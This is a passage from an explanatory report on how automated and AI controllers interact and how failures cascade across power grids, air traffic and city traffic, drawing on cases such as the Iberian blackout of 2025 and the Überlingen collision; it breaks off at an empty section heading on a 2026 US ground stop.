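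Most of this load stayed connected through the first dips in voltage, but about 1,260 MW disconnected at the third because many data centres count disturbances. Their equipment is set to treat three within a minute as a sign that the grid is unreliable. It then moves the building to backup power until someone reconnects it by hand, which took hours in this case. Because the breakers were programmed to try reclosing several times, a single lasting fault caused enough dips to trigger the counters.

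The same thing may have happened in 2026, since the largest group disconnected three seconds after a series of failed attempts to restore the line. But the load came back much sooner than in 2024, and the preliminary findings don't identify the settings responsible.

People in the industry disagree about what went wrong. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said the data centres were "too sensitive" and were disconnecting too early. Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, argues in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that no individual setting was wrong. In his view, companies copied the same designs from site to site and nobody coordinated them with the grid's protection.

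Both can be right, because a setting can suit a building but harm the region. Switching to batteries costs a data centre almost nothing, while a server failure can be very expensive. A company that considers only its own building therefore has good reason to choose a sensitive setting, and gains little by changing it unless other companies do too.

### The German 50.2 Hz problem

Germany found a similar weakness before it caused a blackout. From the mid-2000s, its technical rules required small solar installations to switch off if the grid's frequency reached 50.2 Hz. High frequency means the grid has too much power, so the rule made sense while solar panels were rare. By 2011, if they had all switched off at once, supply could have fallen by several times the 3,000 MW that continental Europe keeps in fast reserve for sudden losses.

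The frequency would have reached the limit for all these installations at the same time. Suppose they had been producing 12,000 MW on a sunny day when a surplus of 3,000 MW pushed the frequency to 50.2 Hz. They would have switched off almost at once and turned the surplus into a shortage of 9,000 MW, three times the reserve. They would have both responded simultaneously and overcorrected. The inverters, which connect solar panels to the grid, were again conventional devices that followed a written rule.

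A 2012 German ordinance ordered changes to roughly 300,000 existing installations. Newer inverters reduce their output gradually, by 40% for each hertz above 50.2, which is the same slope as the 5% droop of a typical power plant. At 50.3 Hz, the 12,000 MW in the example would fall by only 480 MW. Inverters that could not reduce their output gradually received different switch-off frequencies, so that they would disconnect in steps.

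Staggered settings work in this case because each installation that switches off reduces the surplus. Once enough have switched off, the frequency stops rising and the others stay connected. Staggered settings would have helped less with the high voltage in Virginia, where each data centre that disconnected raised the voltage further and pushed the next one closer to its limit. Different limits might have spread out the disconnections and given capacitor banks more time to switch off, but each data centre that disconnected would still have raised the voltage.

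Data centres therefore need ride-through, the ability to stay connected during a short disturbance. Their batteries can feed the servers for the few hundredths of a second that a short circuit lasts, and the building can then return to grid power without starting its generators. In November, PJM (2026) proposed to require ride-through at computing sites of 50 MW or more. PJM already serves about 10,000 MW of such sites and forecasts up to 30,000 MW more by 2030, so an event like the one in July could become much larger. Savalia warns that some existing equipment cannot ride through a disturbance and that replacing it may take years.

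Grid companies can help by telling data centres how often and how quickly their breakers try to restore a line. NERC (2025) also suggests considering the possible loss of load when configuring these attempts. Fewer attempts would mean fewer dips in voltage, but a line would stay out of service more often after a harmless lightning strike.

Reconnecting can cause the same problem in reverse. If 3,800 MW of load returns within one minute, power plants have to raise their output just as suddenly. If the load returns evenly over half an hour, the increase is about 127 MW a minute. Random delays spread out the return without any messages between sites. Britain's smart charging rules require home car chargers to wait a random time, up to ten minutes by default, before they respond to a new price or schedule. Without the delay, 100,000 chargers of 7 kilowatts each could add 700 MW in the second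 a cheap night rate begins.

### Contradictory commands: Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo jet were flying towards the same point at 36,000 feet over Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller in Zurich, working alone at two stations, was responsible for both aircraft. Technicians doing maintenance had shut down a system that displays conflict warnings.

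The air traffic controller noticed the conflict late. Forty-three seconds before the collision, he told the Tupolev's pilots to descend. Seven seconds later, the jets' collision avoidance equipment, TCAS, told the Tupolev's pilots to climb and the 757's pilots to descend. The Tupolev's pilots followed the air traffic controller, who repeated his instruction, while the 757's pilots followed TCAS. Both jets descended and collided just below 35,000 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

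The jets could have stayed apart if both crews had followed the same source of instructions. Under the air traffic controller's instructions, the Tupolev would have descended while the 757 stayed level, and under TCAS's, the Tupolev would have climbed while the 757 descended. Instead, the Tupolev's crew gave priority to the controller and the 757's crew to TCAS, so both jets descended and collided.

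International rules at the time were unclear about whether pilots should follow the controller or TCAS when the two conflicted. The Tupolev's flight manual described air traffic control as the main authority, while the 757's crew had learned to obey TCAS. The same conflict had already nearly caused a collision in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines jets with 677 people on board narrowly missed each other after one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

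In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, explicitly gave TCAS instructions priority over those of air traffic controllers. Once a pilot reports a TCAS instruction, the air traffic controller must stop trying to change that aircraft's path. Any agreed order would have prevented the contradiction, but putting TCAS first is better because it coordinates the two aircraft directly, while an air traffic controller may not know that TCAS has issued an instruction until a pilot reports it.

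Even with one rule for pilots, TCAS could still mispredict what the other aircraft would do. Engineers later improved its software so that it more quickly detects when an aircraft is moving the wrong way and reverses an instruction.

Überlingen involved people and conventional automation, but adding an AI adviser to existing controllers raises the same question. If an AI system recommends one heading, an air traffic controller gives another and TCAS orders a climb, the crew needs to know in advance which one to follow. Traffic signals already have an order of priority, in which the conflict monitor overrides any software.

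### Controllers that meet strangers

Two controllers can each learn a sensible way of behaving and still be incompatible. For example, driving on either side of the road is safe if everyone uses the same side. Hammond and colleagues tested this with language models that chose actions for vehicles when an ambulance needed to pass. They trained one model on the American practice of pulling over to the right and another on an Indian practice of pulling over to the left. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations. Without this training, the models failed in two.

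The models, versions of GPT-3.5, are now old, and the researchers deliberately gave them conflicting rules, so the 77.5% failure rate is a poor guide to how often current systems would clash. But the test shows that making each controller better at its local task can make a pair of them work worse together. The drone fleets in the earlier simulation could work together more easily because they had trained with each other.

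Hammond and colleagues expect this problem to shrink as AI systems get better at communicating and at predicting what others will do. That seems plausible for language-model agents that plan a day's schedule. These abilities will help less when there is no time to exchange messages, such as when two drones are about to collide. Developers can also train a controller with many different partners, so that it does not rely on one partner's behavior. For decisions that must be made within seconds, a published convention is simpler, and it lets a manufacturer test its equipment against a rule instead of every competitor's software.

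### A target that moves as others learn

A learned controller adapts to the network it trains in, which includes the other controllers. If those controllers change, what it learned may no longer be right.

Imagine ten controllers that each correct 5% of a shared error, so that together they correct half of it. Since the other nine correct 45%, any one controller could remove the whole error by correcting 55%. If only one controller learns to do this, the total becomes 100% and the others have nothing left to improve.

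If all ten learn it on the same night, the total becomes 550%, and the error grows to 4.5 times its size at each step. The next night, each controller learns to do nothing because the other nine correct far too much. Once no controller is correcting anything, each learns to correct 100%, for a total of 1,000%. The total can alternate between 0% and 1,000% forever, even though each controller always finds the best response to what the others did the day before.

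Here the controllers overcorrect in how they learn rather than in how they act. The example is much simpler than any actual system, because real learned controllers get more information than a single error. Still, researchers have found such cycles in theory and in small simulated games. Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, reliably finds the best policy for a single learner under modest conditions, but with several learners it may never settle. Hammond and colleagues say they know of no chaotic behaviour of this kind in the most advanced AI systems in use.

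Smaller updates solve the problem in the example. If each controller moves a tenth of the way towards its new best value, all ten reach 10% after one night, and the total is 100%. Updating one controller at a time also works. Hammond and colleagues suggest that the most important systems may need limits on the size and frequency of updates, and rules about whether updates happen at the same time.

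An update that changes how strongly a controller reacts should spread gradually, but one that changes a shared rule, such as which side drones pass on, has to take effect everywhere at once. If only half the drones in a city have switched to passing on the right, they are in more danger than before the update.

### Agents that pass on each other's mistakes

Language-model agents often work in a chain, where one agent's output is the next one's input. One agent might summarise the alarms, a second use the summary to plan a remedy, and a third explain the plan to the operator. If the summary leaves out a detail, the plan and the explanation will lack it too.

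To measure this effect, Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. After each rewrite, they tested how many factual questions the model could still answer from the text. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% at the start to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. The average loss was about 6% per rewrite, small enough that someone checking a single step might not be alarmed.

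The test probably overstates the danger for grid work, because rewriting an article for teenagers or with jokes invites changes, while reporting a voltage requires no rephrasing. In the power flow tests by Rojas and colleagues, a language model passed on the solver's numbers almost unchanged. But a plan also contains conditions and exceptions that don't fit into a table, such as a line that can carry an overload for only ten minutes. Having each agent read the original measurements and limits is safer than having it rely on another agent's summary.

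### Whether AI loosens or tightens the coupling

Gazos and colleagues suggest that AI may loosen tight coupling, based on three functions it can perform in microgrids. Microgrids have little inertia and few reserves, so trouble spreads quickly. A good forecast of a jump in demand leaves time to consider alternatives. Fault detection can isolate a damaged part so that the rest keeps working. An energy management system, which coordinates generators, batteries and customers, can reduce selected loads while keeping the essential ones supplied.

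Each of these functions creates slack that a conventional controller might miss. But Gazos and colleagues point out that research usually studies them one at a time, while a real microgrid could use AI for all of them. The energy manager would then depend on the forecast and the fault detector, which both depend on the energy manager to keep the microgrid in a condition they can recognise.

In a microgrid, an error in the demand forecast can cause the fault detector to disconnect a healthy line, even when the detector and the energy manager both act as they were trained to. For example, the forecast might predict an evening demand of 5 MW when actual demand will be 6 MW. The energy manager then sells stored energy in the afternoon that it will need later, and in the evening it has to draw current through lines that normally carry little. If the fault detector was not trained on this pattern,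 it may mistake it for a short circuit and disconnect a healthy line.

Forecasts with reliable uncertainty estimates would reduce this risk, because the energy manager could keep more in reserve on days when the forecast is less certain. But Gazos and colleagues note that neural networks are not yet good at producing these estimates. In fault detection, a larger model can distinguish more kinds of faults but takes longer to respond, and a microgrid may not have that time. The researchers therefore suggest pairing a central AI system with simple, fast devices at each location, though this adds more controllers that can interact.

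The argument for looser coupling is strongest for a single AI function that gives people or other controllers more time. It weakens with each added function that acts on another's output. Gazos and colleagues recommend mapping the dependencies between AI components before installation, monitoring them afterwards, and keeping a conventional controller ready to take over. In the example above, that controller would have to use direct measurements, because a backup that used the same forecast would sell the same energy.

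## How a local fault spreads through a network

A failure can spread even when every controller reacts sensibly, because the current or traffic that one component carried has to go somewhere else. In a power grid, the current moves to other lines almost instantly. The same process takes minutes or hours on streets and in airline schedules, so people have a chance to stop it.

### Overload cascades

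Suppose five equal lines carry 400 MW to a city. Each is rated at 105 MW, and protection systems disconnect any line that carries more.

| Lines in service | Load on each line (MW) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | The network holds |
| 4 | 100 | The network holds |
| 3 | 133 | All three lines overload and disconnect |

The network meets the N-1 rule because it survives the loss of any one line. After a second loss, the city gets no power, although the three undamaged lines could still have delivered 315 MW. Cutting the city's demand by 85 MW before the relays acted would have kept the other 315 MW supplied.

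After the first loss, the operator has to bring the flow down to 315 MW before the network can survive another.

A cascade of this kind blacked out part of the Czech Republic in July 2025. *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026), by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's high-voltage grid companies, describes how a broken wire disconnected a 400-kilovolt (kV) line. Power plants in one area then unexpectedly reduced their output, and within a couple of minutes other lines were overloaded. A 220 kV line disconnected, followed by the area's two remaining connections. This left the area isolated, with far too little generation. Automatic equipment cut off some customers, but the frequency still fell and the whole area lost power.

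Real cascades are less orderly than the five-line example. According to *Obtaining statistics of cascading line outages spreading in an electric transmission network* (2015), only about a sixth of outages in one network's records were followed by an outage on a neighbouring line, and over half were followed by one further away. A controller that observes only its immediate neighbours, as many learned traffic signals do, would miss most of those more distant outages.

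### How far failures usually spread

A simple estimate treats a cascade like a family tree. If each failure causes λ further failures on average, one initial failure leads to an expected total of

1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1 / (1 − λ)

This holds for λ below 1. With λ = 0.5 the expected total is two failures, and with λ = 0.9 it is ten. When λ is 1 or more, the sum has no limit. A program that saves money by loading lines closer to their ratings could raise λ, and the same increase does much more harm on a grid where λ is already close to 1.

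*Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data* (Dobson, Carrington and colleagues, 2017) measured λ from 14 years of records at a large North American grid company. It counted outages less than an hour apart as one cascade, and outages within a minute of each other as one round. The records contained 6,687 cascades, 84% of which ended after the first round. Overall, λ was 0.28, meaning that each outage led to an average of 0.28 outages in the next round. One initial outage therefore led to an expected total of about 1.4, including itself.

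λ was 0.55 in cascades that involved bad weather and 0.13 in the others. Some of this difference may be an artefact, because a storm can break several lines independently within an hour and the method counts those failures as one cascade.

Using the same records, Dobson (2018) found in *Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric* that each further round of a cascade makes another more likely, which the average doesn't show. On his fitted curve, about one in six cascades gets past the first round, but just over half of those that reach a third round go on to a fourth. If λ stayed at 0.28, fewer than one cascade in 50,000 would reach a tenth round. In Dobson's fit, about one in 200 does, and one in 27 during storms. The branching estimate is therefore reasonable for ordinary outages but underestimates the chance of the rare long cascades that cause large blackouts.

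Records of real blackouts support the same conclusion. *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* covers 646 North American blackouts from 1984 to 2002. In the upper range, blackouts ten times as large were only about ten times as rare. If sizes had followed an exponential distribution with an average of 1,000 MW, blackouts above 10,000 MW would have been about 8,000 times as rare as those above 1,000 MW. *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (2023) lists similar patterns in New Zealand, China and Norway.

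Researchers disagree about why a few blackouts are far larger than the rest. One explanation is that cascades of failures lengthen as they spread. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020) proposes instead that a blackout's size depends mostly on the largest city it cuts off, and a few cities are far larger than the rest. If that is right, better control could make large blackouts rarer without making the worst ones smaller.

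Large blackouts may also not have a meaningful average cost. If the chance that a blackout affects more than x customers is proportional to 1/x^α, the average number affected is finite only if α is above 1, which is likely according to the city study. But cost may grow faster than the number of customers affected. If cost is proportional to blackout size raised to the power ρ, *Heavy tails in dynamic flow networks* (2026) shows that the exponent for cost is α/ρ. For example, if α = 1.2 and ρ = 1.5, the exponent is 0.8 and the average cost is infinite. One new blackout can then cost more than all the earlier ones combined, so a few years without a large blackout would be weak evidence that a new controller, AI or not, has made the grid safer.

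### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

A cascade can spread through rising voltage as well as overload. In April 2025, rising voltage disconnected one power plant after another until Spain and Portugal had no power. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) calls it Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by overvoltage.

On the day of the Iberian blackout, wind and solar plants were producing about 70% of Spain's power, much of it in the southwest. Only ten conventional plants were providing continuous voltage control, and few of them were in the south, according to *Iberian blackout*, a talk by Bialek, a power engineer at Imperial College London. Plants mainly affect the voltage near them, so those in the north could do little to control it in the south.

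The trouble began with oscillations, in which power swings back and forth between parts of a grid. At 12:03, a faulty converter, the electronics that connect a plant to the grid, caused an oscillation of 0.63 cycles per second that lasted five minutes. At 12:19, a slower oscillation of 0.2 cycles per second began between Iberia and eastern Europe.

Operators in Spain and France followed an agreed procedure and stopped both oscillations. They reconnected lines to strengthen the grid and reduced Spain's exports to France. Both steps left less current on each line, which raised the voltage. A line's capacitance supplies a nearly constant amount of reactive power, while the amount the line absorbs depends on the square of its current. For example, a line might supply 60 megavars (Mvar, the unit of reactive power) and absorb 80 at full current. At half the current it would absorb only 20, so it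 would go from taking 20 Mvar out of the grid to adding 40.

At 12:32 the voltage was still within limits. The collapse then took about 90 seconds.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise quickly, and large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 MW over 48 seconds |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, and with it plants producing 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Plants producing 727 MW disconnect near Badajoz |
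| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Plants producing another 928 MW disconnect in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects |
| 12:33:29 | The blackout is complete |

The plants near Granada were absorbing 165 Mvar when they disconnected. Losing that absorption raised the voltage for the remaining plants, and so did the lighter load on the lines.

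### Why the voltage kept rising

Most of Spain's wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, as the rules required. They absorbed reactive power in proportion to the active power they produced, whatever the voltage was. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) calculates that when the large plants cut their output by 500 MW, they also absorbed about 100 Mvar less reactive power. This raised the voltage when it needed to come down. The equipment could have regulated voltage instead. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) notes that the Spanish grid company had asked for a rule change and was waiting for approval.

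Conventional plants had to adjust their reactive power as the voltage changed, but several large ones delivered the required amount less than 75% of the time. The rules didn't specify how fast plants had to respond and set no penalty for falling short.

Operators also had shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. They had switched some off when the voltage dipped during the oscillations, and at 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected. The grid collapsed in less time than it took to switch the rest back on by hand.

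Protection settings left almost no margin above the grid's permitted voltage. Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV, while the harmonised European limit is 420 kV. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Some owners had set their relays to trip at lower voltages or without delay. When the relay near Granada tripped, the high-voltage side of the transformer was at 417.9 kV, which was within even the European limit. The relay was measuring the other side, where the transformer's fixed ratio made the voltage higher relative to its normal level. Digital Substation, a trade publication, counts at least ten disconnections that broke the rules.

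Rooftop panels and other units below 1 MW, which operators could not monitor live, made matters worse. Data from two manufacturers show that many of these units disconnected as the voltage rose. Partly as a result, local networks drew about 317 MW more from the high-voltage grid in the first minute. Investigators could not establish how much of that increase was due to small solar units.

The last defence was automatic load shedding, which disconnects customers when the frequency falls. It worked as designed, but it was designed for a shortage of power. Customers' equipment also absorbs reactive power, so disconnecting it raised the voltage again and more plants disconnected.

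Portugal requires its renewable plants to help control voltage, and none of its generators disconnected until 12:33:18, when the Spanish grid was already collapsing. Bialek argues that Portugal's grid collapsed because of its connection to Spain, not because of its own voltage. Portugal's grid company finished restoring its network at 00:22 the next morning, and Spain's at about 04:00. Attempts to restart from local plants failed in several Spanish regions, which then had to wait for power from their neighbours.

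### A grid that had passed its tests

Digital Substation reports that the system had met the N-1 rule all morning, according to the grid companies' calculations. The grid should survive the loss of a single nuclear reactor, and the first large disconnection, of 355 MW, was much smaller than that.

An N-1 calculation assumes that the remaining components stay connected and behave as agreed. Red Eléctrica's *The SO presents its report* (2025) confirms that the Spanish grid company's daily calculations always assumed that every plant met its obligations. But Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) reports that the panel found plants had fallen short before. The calculations therefore modelled a grid with better voltage control than the real one. Standard checks also cover the voltage on the high-voltage grid but not the voltage at the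 plants' relays, where the disconnections began.

Relays in Spain disconnected individual plants and transformers to protect them from high voltage while the network collapsed. Disconnecting a plant removes some of the grid's ability to control voltage. Relays on the border, however, protected the wider network by separating the failing grid from a healthy one. The lines to France disconnected automatically, which kept most of Europe supplied, as heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* points out.

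The panel did not assign blame. Red Eléctrica maintains that it "did not fail", while Spain's regulator opened proceedings in April 2026 against the grid company and several power companies. The same mechanism blacked out North Macedonia three weeks after the Iberian blackout. ENTSO-E (2026) found that voltages above 420 kV disconnected every transformer between the country's 400 kV and 110 kV networks.

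### Whether better control would have helped

The accounts of the investigation describe relays, converters and manual switches, but no learned controller. The blackout shows how quickly any controller would have had to act, but not how well AI would have controlled the grid. The panel concluded that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds. By then, only equipment that regulates voltage continuously could have helped.

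The panel's main recommendation was that plants should regulate voltage themselves instead of running at a fixed power factor. It also called for live monitoring of reactive power reserves, a stricter voltage limit in Spain and checks on protection settings. Power Magazine reports that the panel recommended switching the shunt reactors automatically, but Enlit reports only a recommendation to study the problem and consider a common European approach. In the panel's simulations, more inertia did not prevent the collapse. None of these remedies requires AI. An ordinary voltage regulator at a power plant measures the voltage locally and responds within a few hundred milliseconds.

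Albustami and Taha tested some of these ideas on an invented 2,000-node grid, stressed to resemble Spain's. When renewable plants cut their output by 708 MW, the first plant disconnected after 15 seconds, and the whole area separated from its neighbours four seconds later. When the plants regulated voltage, none disconnected. This result supports the panel's main recommendation, although the simulation is not a model of Iberia and its voltage rose more slowly than Spain's did.

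Software could have helped most before 12:32, when operators still had several minutes to act. Albustami and Taha also wrote a program that predicts, without machine learning, which relays a given event would trigger. On the invented grid, before the output reduction, it flagged all 33 events that proved dangerous in full simulations, along with 11 harmless ones. A tool like this might have warned Spanish operators that reconnecting lines would use up their voltage margin.

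But the program needs the voltage at each relay. On four other test grids, it could not classify 79% of the plants when it had the transformer settings but no measurements of the plants' power. Spain's operators lacked much of this information. A learned controller would have lacked the same data, and unless its developers had trained it to report the gaps, it might have filled them with confident guesses.

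Some disconnections happen too fast for any controller to prevent. On the test grids, 60 events pushed at least one further relay to its limit. In 34 of these cases, fast changes in reactive power could keep all the relays below their limits for the next second. In most of the others, the voltage jumped past a limit before any device could respond, so the only protection was to leave more margin beforehand.

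Faster control could also have made things worse. When the relays in the invented grid acted after 0.05 seconds instead of one second, the area separated 2.3 seconds after the first disconnection instead of 4.1. A learned controller rewarded only for stopping oscillations might have reconnected the same lines as the human operators, only sooner, and raised the voltage just as much. Reactors that all switch at the same voltage could overcorrect together, as the German solar panels would have done at 50.2 Hz. Programs that trade electricity can also make plants change their output faster. When prices turn negative, many solar plants can cut production at once, and the panel recommended smoothing such changes.

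### Gridlock on city streets

An overloaded street does not disconnect. Cars keep entering until it is full, and the queue then blocks the junction behind it.

Suppose 600 cars an hour can get through a junction from one lane, but 900 arrive. The queue grows by five cars a minute. A 100-metre lane has room for about 15 cars, so it fills in three minutes. Cars coming from the previous junction then have nowhere to go, and some stop inside that junction and block the cross traffic, including drivers who never intended to use the full street. The blocked cross traffic forms its own queue, which may soon reach another junction.

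If queues fill all four sides of a city block, and the first driver in each queue is waiting to turn into the next side, nobody can move, whatever colour the lights are. Each queue is stuck behind the next one, all the way round the block.

A whole district can lock up in a similar way. Suppose drivers complete 6,000 trips an hour when there are 2,000 cars on the district's streets, but only 3,000 when there are 4,000 cars and queues block the junctions. With 2,000 cars on its streets, the district can take in 5,000 an hour without filling up. Then an accident briefly pushes the number of cars to 4,000. Now 5,000 an hour enter and 3,000 leave, so the district keeps filling even after the police have cleared the accident. To reverse this, the city has to hold cars at red lights on the edge of the district so that fewer than 3,000 an hour get in.

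A signal controller that only maximises the number of cars crossing its own junction would make gridlock worse by sending cars into a full street. Versions of max-pressure control that account for the length of each road avoid this, but a local rule still can't detect that the whole district is filling up. Coordinated control, by AI or a simpler program, has a clear advantage here, and traffic officers have minutes to correct it if it goes wrong.

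### Late aircraft and late crews

An airliner may make five or more short flights a day, so one late arrival can delay the rest. Airlines usually include some slack in the time they schedule on the ground. Suppose the first flight of the day arrives an hour late. The table shows how late each flight is if the ground crew can make up 15 minutes or only five between flights.

| Flight | Delay with 15 minutes of slack | Delay with 5 minutes of slack |
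|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 45 | 55 |
| 3 | 30 | 50 |
| 4 | 15 | 45 |
| 5 | 0 | 40 |
| Total | 150 | 250 |

The delay branches when the pilots and the aircraft are assigned to different flights next. The late aircraft delays its own next flight, and the aircraft the pilots are due to fly has to wait for them even if it arrived on time. If both of those flights pass the delay on in the same way, the number of late flights doubles at each step. Slack in the schedule eventually absorbs the delay, and the schedule usually recovers overnight. But pilots may work only a limited number of hours. If they reach the limit, the airline may have to cancel their next flight, which can leave the aircraft in the wrong city the following morning.

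Airlines limit the damage by keeping spare aircraft and crews on standby, which costs money even when they aren't needed. A scheduling program, AI or not, that is designed to minimize idle time will remove this slack unless its objective also includes the cost of delays. Removing it would make the system more tightly coupled, even if the equipment that keeps aircraft apart stayed the same.

### When stopping is safe

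A safe state is a condition in which a system can wait without causing harm. A flight that has not departed is easy to keep in a safe state. An aircraft at the gate stays safe with no one controlling it, so a flow manager can halt departures to an airport until a storm passes or a computer works again. The halt delays later flights but puts nobody in danger.

Aircraft in flight cannot stop, have limited fuel, and need air traffic controllers to keep them apart until they land. Halting departures still helps, because the number of aircraft to manage then falls as flights land. An airline or air navigation provider can therefore switch off a faulty AI planner and hold flights on the ground, but it can't switch off an AI controller that separates aircraft in flight unless a person or another system takes over at once.

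Streets are somewhere in between. If every light at a junction turns red, cars can wait there safely for a while, but they may block ambulances, and a gridlocked district does not clear while everyone waits.

A power grid has no safe way to stop. If it does, hospitals have to switch to generators and water pumps fail. Restarting it is also difficult, because most large power plants need electricity for their own pumps and fans. Operators have to begin with the few plants that can start without outside power, build small islands of supply around them, keep supply and demand balanced in each, and join the islands once their frequencies match.

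Operators or automatic equipment can disconnect some customers, or split the grid so that a failure stays on one side. The smaller grid that remains is the closest thing to a safe state. Each remaining part still needs its frequency and voltage controlled from the first second, and in Spain even disconnecting customers pushed the voltage higher. A faulty AI controller therefore can't shut itself off unless another controller is ready to take over while the grid keeps running.

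## How failures cross from one infrastructure to another

Power grids, air traffic and city traffic all depend on telecommunications, and air and city traffic also depend on the grid. A failure in one system can therefore stop another that has nothing wrong with it. In December 2025 a fire at a San Francisco substation left driverless cars stopped in junctions, and in November 2026 a problem with a router in Arkansas kept aircraft on the ground across the United States.

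### Kinds of dependence

*Identifying and Analyzing Dependencies in and among Complex Cyber Physical Systems* describes a widely used scheme by Rinaldi and colleagues that classifies dependencies as physical, cyber, geographic or logical. In a physical dependency, a system needs what another system produces, such as electricity for traffic lights. In a cyber dependency, it needs data, such as the radar readings that air traffic controllers receive over telecommunications lines.

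A geographic dependence comes from location alone. A power cable and a data cable that cross the same bridge can both fail in one flood, even if neither uses the other. Logical dependences include all the remaining links, such as when market prices make many solar plants cut their output at once.

A shared supplier can also link systems that have no direct connection. In the United States, one company, L3Harris, runs the network that carries every clearance to a pilot and every radar return on an air traffic controller's screen (L3Harris, 2026). L3Harris (2025) reports that the network has more than 4,400 sites and 29,000 services and is 99.99971% reliable, which allows about a minute and a half of downtime a year. If that figure is an average over all services, it doesn't show whether they fail separately or together. Scattered failures of single services could produce the same average as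 all services failing at once for a quarter of an hour each decade, but only a simultaneous failure would ground aircraft.

Dependence between infrastructures can be one-way or mutual. Traffic lights depend on the grid, which barely depends on them. The grid and its communication network depend on each other, which engineers call interdependence.

### Two networks that need each other

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) analyses the simplest case of mutual dependence, using a network of power stations and a network of computers, each with random links between its nodes. Every station relies on one computer for control, and that computer relies on the station for electricity, so if either stops, both stop. A node also stops if it loses its connection to the largest connected group in its own network.

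Failures then pass back and forth:

1. Some power stations fail at random, and their computers stop with them.
2. Some of the other stations are now cut off from the main group of stations. They stop, and so do their computers.
3. The loss of those computers cuts off more computers. They stop, and so do their stations.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until no more nodes stop or none are left.

Let p be the share of nodes that survive the initial failure, k the average number of links per node, and x the share still working at the end. For a large random network,

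x = p · (1 − e^(−kx))  (single network)

x = p · (1 − e^(−kx))²  (coupled pair)

The term in brackets is the probability that a node has at least one link to the surviving group. A node in the coupled pair needs such a link in both networks, so the term is squared.

The square changes the outcome a great deal. A single network falls apart when p drops to 1/k, and the pair when p drops to 2.4554/k. With four links per node, the single network holds together until only 25% of its nodes remain, while the pair collapses at about 61%. Solving the two equations for k = 4 gives these shares:

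| Nodes left after the initial failure | Still working, single network | Still working, coupled pair |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87% | 84% |
| 80% | 76% | 71% |
| 70% | 65% | 56% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 61% | 54% | 0% |
| 40% | 26% | 0% |
| 25% | 0% | 0% |

The single network shrinks gradually to nothing, while the pair still has 31% of its nodes working at the threshold and none just below it. This collapse is hard to predict from small failures, because the pair does almost as well as the single network when 90% of the nodes are left.

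The collapse itself can also look harmless for a while. This is how it proceeds, by the same equations, when 60% of the nodes survive the initial failure:

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still working | 60% | 53% | 43% | 36% | 33% | 30% | 27% | 22% | 11% | 0% |

The loss is nine percentage points in the second round but only about 1.5 in each round from the seventh to the ninth. An operator who judged by this trend would think the cascade was dying out, but it would destroy everything five rounds later.

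Buldyrev and colleagues also found that hubs, nodes with many links, stop being an advantage when two networks depend on each other. Hubs hold a single network together when nodes fail at random, but in a coupled pair, a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network and stop working when that node fails.

### When a link makes the grid safer

In that model, stations fail if they lose the communication network, but the network never helps them. In practice, grid companies install communications to detect and respond to trouble. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* (Korkali, Veneman and colleagues, 2017) added this benefit and reached the opposite conclusion in most cases.

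They simulated the Polish grid with a 2,383-node model in which current shifts to other lines after a failure. The model's control centre collects measurements once a minute and reduces demand or generation to relieve overloaded lines, but only at nodes it can reach through the communication network. The researchers made 5% of the nodes fail at random and estimated how often the grid could still serve at least half of its demand. They then varied the share of nodes with a communication link.

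| Model | When a communication node fails | When a power node loses supply | Effect of more links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buldyrev | Its power node fails | Its communication node fails | Less robust |
| "Vulnerable" | Local generators and customers disconnect | Its communication node fails | Less robust |
| "Intermediate" | The control centre cannot see or control that place | Its communication node may fail, depending on how much demand was lost | More robust |
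| "Ideal" | The control centre cannot see or control that place | Its communication node runs on batteries | More robust |

The result therefore depends on whether a power plant can keep running without its communication link, whether the communication node has its own power, and whether the control centre makes good use of the connection. Real grids are closest to the "Intermediate" version. Most communication nodes have batteries, and a plant that loses contact still has its governor, which works without messages. Korkali and colleagues call the "Vulnerable" version unrealistic.

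AI could make it more plausible that a broken data line would stop a power plant. This would happen if a grid company replaced the plant's local controls with a learned controller in a distant data centre and the plant could not run without it. Keeping a simple local controller as a fallback avoids this.

The Polish simulation still understates the harm that communication failures can cause. It leaves out voltage, so it could not reproduce a collapse like the Iberian blackout. It also assumes that the control centre calculates the right orders, and that a communication node either works correctly or stops transmitting. Neither study modelled a node that keeps running but sends incorrect messages.

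*Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks (2011)* models two grids that can pass load to each other. Adding a few links between them cut the chance of a large cascade in one grid by 70%, because the neighbour could absorb some of the load. Beyond a certain number, more links made large cascades more likely, because the neighbour's cascades also spread across them. Korkali and colleagues found no such optimal number of links, but they studied links that carry information rather than load.

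### The US ground stop of 13 November 2026

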